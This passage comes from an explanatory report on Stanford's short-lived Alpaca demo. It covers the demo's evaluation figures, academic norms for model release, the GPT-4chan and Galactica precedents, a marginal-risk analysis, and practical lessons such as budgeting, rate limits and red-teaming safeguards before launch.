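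The figure is a little less impressive than it looks, because the systems ranged from plain LLaMA, which won 11% of the public comparisons, to GPT-4, which won 79%. Almost any sensible test would put those two in the right order. The agreement also covers only simple, harmless requests. The researchers had removed the unsafe questions, so the 200 instructions cannot show what got past the demo's filter, although the full records might.

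Dubois and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge the models on the 805 public instructions. The crowdworkers preferred Alpaca to text-davinci-003 40.7% of the time, whereas the student authors had split almost evenly at launch, 90 to 89. The crowdworker result has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 37% to 44%, compared with 43% to 58% for the launch result. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a difference this large between the two results.

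Both results can be accurate, because the tests used different instructions and judges. The launch test used only instructions from the self-instruct project, which supplied 252 of the 805 in the later test. The crowdworkers who judged the later test tended to favour longer answers, and the students who judged the launch test had built Alpaca and may have had other preferences. The later test is the better guide to how Alpaca compared with text-davinci-003 in general, since it was larger and used outside judges. It weakens the launch claim that the two models performed very similarly, but Alpaca was still far ahead of plain LLaMA, which won 6.5% of its comparisons.

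The same test suggests that copying Alpaca could have been even cheaper. A version trained on 10,000 of the 52,000 examples won 44.3% of the time, slightly more often than the full model. Dubois and colleagues did not think the smaller version was really much better, but they saw little or no gain from the other 42,000 examples. At Stanford's prices, 10,000 examples would have cost less than $100.

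## What lessons does it hold for academic model releases?

Neither Stanford nor any of Alpaca's authors appears to have published a post-mortem of the demo or said publicly what they would do differently. Researchers have published general advice on releasing models, much of it written at the Stanford centre that released Alpaca. More specific lessons about money, filters, data and public statements are inferences from what happened.

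### CRFM's proposal for a review board

In May 2022, ten months before Alpaca, CRFM published *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, by Percy Liang, Bommasani and colleagues. The paper argued that developers should not each decide alone what to release, because one careless release could harm many people and developers who worked separately would keep rediscovering the same problems. Liang, the first author, directed CRFM and later became one of Alpaca's eight authors.

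They proposed a board to handle researchers' requests for access to large models. A developer would announce which models were available, and a researcher would submit a two- or three-page proposal that included a plan for managing risks. At least three board members, one of them the developer, would review it and recommend approval, rejection or delay. The developer would make the final decision and could overrule the board, but would have to do so openly.

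Liang and colleagues also recommended widening access in stages, from trusted colleagues to approved applicants and then to the public. Before the public release, the developer should allow time for analysis and the model should pass a safety standard. Developers should then maintain the release as they would software, by accepting fault reports and telling users about changes.

Liang and colleagues wrote only about giving researchers access, and explicitly set aside "deploying to users for testing and collecting feedback", which fairly describes the Alpaca demo. The training data and code were within their scope, and the Alpaca team released both to everyone on the first day. The team's announcement does not mention any outside review.

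The demo would have had trouble meeting the safety condition, since the team wrote at launch that it had not designed adequate safety measures for general use. Opening the demo first to researchers who applied for access would have been a reasonable compromise, because they could have tested the filter before the public used it. The team could still have reached the broad audience it wanted a few weeks later.

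Several groups were trying to instruction-tune LLaMA, and Stanford might have lost its lead if it had delayed the release for a review lasting weeks. Liang and colleagues had themselves written that organisations put too little into responsible development because they have strong economic reasons to move quickly. Academics have a similar reason to hurry, because they get credit for being first.

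### The GPT-4chan statement

A month after the proposal, Liang publicly condemned another researcher's release. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, described the case in detail. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube audience, had fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on posts from a 4chan message board known for racist and other hateful content. Bots running the resulting model, GPT-4chan, then posed as people and wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board within days. Kilcher also released the model and a website where anyone could try it.

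On 21 June 2022 Liang and Rob Reich, another Stanford professor and a co-author of the proposal, circulated a statement against the deployment. They accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but they objected to Kilcher's use of the model to post hateful comments without disclosing that a bot wrote them. By 5 July, 360 people had signed, including Hashimoto, who advised Alpaca's student authors the following year.

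Stanford's release of Alpaca differed from the Kilcher deployment that its researchers had condemned. Visitors to the demo knew they were using a language model, and the team had trained it on general instructions instead of hate speech. The team also added a filter and a watermark, and published its reasons for thinking the benefits outweighed the risks. The Gradient found it unclear whether Kilcher had weighed benefits against risks at all.

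One argument for release was similar in both cases. Kilcher replied to critics that people could do the same harm with existing models, including GPT-J. Stanford argued that, once its recipe was public, releasing the data, weights and code would add little risk. The Gradient answered Kilcher that a finished model saves people several steps that are hard for a programmer who knows little about AI. This objection also applies to Alpaca, but less strongly, because Alpaca was a general assistant, whereas GPT-4chan was especially good at producing abuse.

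### How open was Alpaca?

A month before Alpaca's release, Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged releases on a scale with six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system
- staged release, where the developer widens access over time
- hosted access, where people use the model on the developer's servers
- access through an API, which lets other people's software send the model requests
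- downloadable, where people can run the model themselves
- fully open, where the data, code and documentation are public too

Releasing a model more openly lets outside researchers learn more about it but gives its developer less control. A developer that hosts a model can cut off a user, but researchers can do little more than type requests and read the answers. If researchers can download the model, they can examine its inner workings, but the developer can no longer see how anyone uses it.

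Alpaca's release combined different levels of openness. Stanford hosted the model, which suggests a fairly controlled release, but also gave away nearly everything needed to build a copy. Solaiman treats materials for replication as a separate part of a release and warns that people can adapt them for harmful purposes. The cost of training is normally a barrier to using such materials, but Alpaca's last training step was cheap. A team planning a similarly mixed release should judge its openness by the most open part. By that measure, Alpaca was already close to downloadable on launch day for anyone who had LLaMA, and the weight diff, released after the demo closed, made it more so.

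Solaiman also lists controls other than filters. Rate limits cap how much text each visitor can generate, user accounts help a host trace abuse, and logs help it spot patterns of harmful requests. Rate limits would have addressed both of Stanford's stated reasons for the closure, because they reduce computing costs and the amount of harmful text one person can produce. Taori and colleagues did not mention limits or accounts in their announcement, although the demo may have had them.

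### Other models that went offline

Meta had a similar experience in November 2022, when it put up a demo of Galactica, a language model meant to show how AI could write academic papers. Meta withdrew the demo within three days, after members of the public pointed out risks such as disinformation. Solaiman used Galactica as an example of how a demo lets many people find a model's flaws quickly. Voicebot's *Stanford Closes Meta LLaMA-Based Alpaca Generative AI Demo* compared the two closures and recalled that people had mocked Galactica for nonsensical essays.

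| | Time online | Who ended access | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, June 2022 | Less than three weeks | Hugging Face, the host | Risk of misuse for harmful content, according to its notice |
| Galactica, November 2022 | Three days | Meta | Public criticism of false and harmful text, according to Solaiman and Voicebot |
| Alpaca, March 2023 | About a week | Stanford | Hosting costs and inadequate filters, according to its statement |

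False answers do seem to have contributed to the withdrawal of Galactica, so reporters had a recent precedent when they gave the same explanation for Alpaca. But they were a more serious failing in Galactica, because Meta had presented it as a tool for scientific writing, whereas Stanford had presented Alpaca as a flawed model for researchers to study.

GPT-4chan shows how little removing a model can achieve once people have downloaded it. Hugging Face first restricted access and then removed the model, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several of them had posted copies elsewhere. Stanford's demo was easier to withdraw because visitors had received only the model's answers.

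### The marginal risk of the demo and the recipe

A year after Alpaca, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to estimate marginal risk in six steps:

1. Name the threat and the people who might carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
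5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also judged that the risk added by open models depended heavily on the threat, with little added for automated searches for software flaws but a good deal for fake sexual images of real people.

Kapoor and colleagues designed the method for models with public weights, but it also works reasonably well for a hosted demo. Without Alpaca, a person with no technical skill who wanted to write scam emails could write them by hand or try ChatGPT. Email providers already filter scams, and their filters can catch a message whether a person or a model wrote it. There is no public evidence that anyone used the Alpaca demo for scams. If someone had, Stanford could have blocked them or switched off the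 demo.

The demo therefore probably added little risk, and Stanford could end it at any time. This estimate assumes that a scammer could get similar help from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT reliably refused such requests and Alpaca did not, the demo added more risk.

The training recipe posed a different threat. Before 13 March, a programmer with a leaked copy of LLaMA who wanted to generate thousands of scam emails unmonitored could prompt plain LLaMA for them or use the published self-instruct method to make training data. Stanford's release saved the programmer the cost of the data and the effort of finding settings that worked. The emails would still have to get past the same filters, but Stanford could not monitor or withdraw the programmer's copy.

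Publishing the recipe probably added more risk than hosting the demo, and that added risk was permanent. How much more it added depends on how soon someone else would have published an equivalent. If another group would have done so within weeks, which seems likely given the race to tune LLaMA, Stanford mostly made the risk arrive earlier.

By this analysis, Stanford withdrew the less risky part of its release. That may still have been the right decision, because a release's benefits matter as well as its marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits or count what the public loses when a developer withholds a model. The recipe was still useful to other researchers and, unlike the demo, cost Stanford almost nothing to keep online.

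The method also covers only risks that people already know about. This is an argument for public demos, since strangers try things a model's makers would not think of.

### Advice to the US government

On 12 June 2023, six days after the senators' letter to Meta, five researchers from CRFM, its parent institute and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) sent advice on AI accountability to an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The five, who included Liang, Bommasani and Kapoor, gave their own views, not those of their universities. Their submission cites Alpaca as an example of the research that LLaMA's release had made possible (Stanford CRFM and Princeton CITP, 2023).

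The researchers argued that the government should encourage open models while addressing their risks. They said it should require developers to test open models and publish the results before release, and hold companies responsible for the products they build with such models. It should also strengthen defenses where misuse causes harm, such as on social media platforms, and fund research on the risks and how to reduce them.

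Stanford had two of these roles in March 2023, as a developer when it published the recipe and as a service provider when it opened the demo. The researchers' second recommendation would make whoever runs the service responsible for protecting users. Stanford accepted a similar responsibility when it closed the demo because of problems with its filters but left the data and code online. It is less clear whether consumer rules would cover a free research demo.

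A few months later, Stanford law professor Daniel Ho recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents involving AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023), an account of a workshop organised by CRFM and CITP. The Alpaca demo shows why this could be useful, since visitors could flag worrying answers but other researchers never saw a summary of what they flagged.

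All this advice comes from a small group of people. Liang helped write the 2022 proposal, the Alpaca announcement, the 2023 submission and the 2024 paper on marginal risk. Because the people who worked on release policy were close to the Alpaca project, it is more striking that the 2022 proposal left out demos. Their later work is also not an independent judgement on the episode.

### Practical lessons from the demo

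One demo that closed after a week cannot prove much about how to run others, but some of its problems were avoidable.

A research group should budget for hosting a demo as well as training the model. Even a week of hosting could have cost Stanford more than making the model. A group can cap the bill by setting a spending limit and a closing date before it opens a demo, and it would also have less to explain when the demo closed as planned.

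Some of this is beyond a single group's control. Douwe Kiela told The Stanford Daily that one of the safest ways forward was to keep the technology from being "in too few hands", and that places like Stanford needed to do such research in the open. Universities can do less of it if only companies can afford to keep models online, so the 2023 submission asked for more public investment in computing for academics.

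A group should also match its safeguards to the risks it has named. Stanford warned of spam, fraud and disinformation, then installed a filter with no category for any of them. Other releases have had similar gaps. Solaiman notes that the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, mainly blocked sexual images and let through violence and gore. Before launch, a team could write down each risk, the measure against it and what that measure would miss. For spam, a limit on volume would probably do more than a filter. For falsehoods, the team would need prominent warnings or a smaller audience.

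The team could have tested its safeguards more before opening the demo to the public. Taori and colleagues listed automatic red teaming, in which software searches for requests that make a model misbehave, as future work. Meta did extensive red teaming before it released Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, as one of its managers explained at the 2023 workshop. A university group that cannot match Meta's effort can still ask a dozen colleagues to spend an afternoon trying to get past the filter.

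A demo's terms of use should let researchers share what visitors type. Stanford's did not, so the AlpacaFarm researchers could not publish the demo instructions they used. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open models generally lack the logs and feedback that closed developers use to improve their models. A demo could ask visitors for permission to publish their requests, and still work for those who refuse. The team would have to remove personal details before publishing, and it would lose some of the most revealing requests, because people with bad intentions are unlikely to agree.

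Finally, a group that closes a demo should say precisely why. Precision doesn't always prevent misreporting. AI Business had Stanford's statement and still blamed hallucination in its headline. But the word "inadequacies" was vague enough to invite guesses, and one more sentence could have made clear how the filter had failed. Stanford could also have published the number of flagged answers of each kind while withholding the requests that produced them, so as not to help people repeat the abuse.

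A team that closes a demo should also make clear whether the closure is permanent. Stanford's two notices differed on this. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, keeps a copy of the front page of Stanford's code repository. In that copy, last updated in May 2025, the notice still described the demo as suspended more than two years after the closure.
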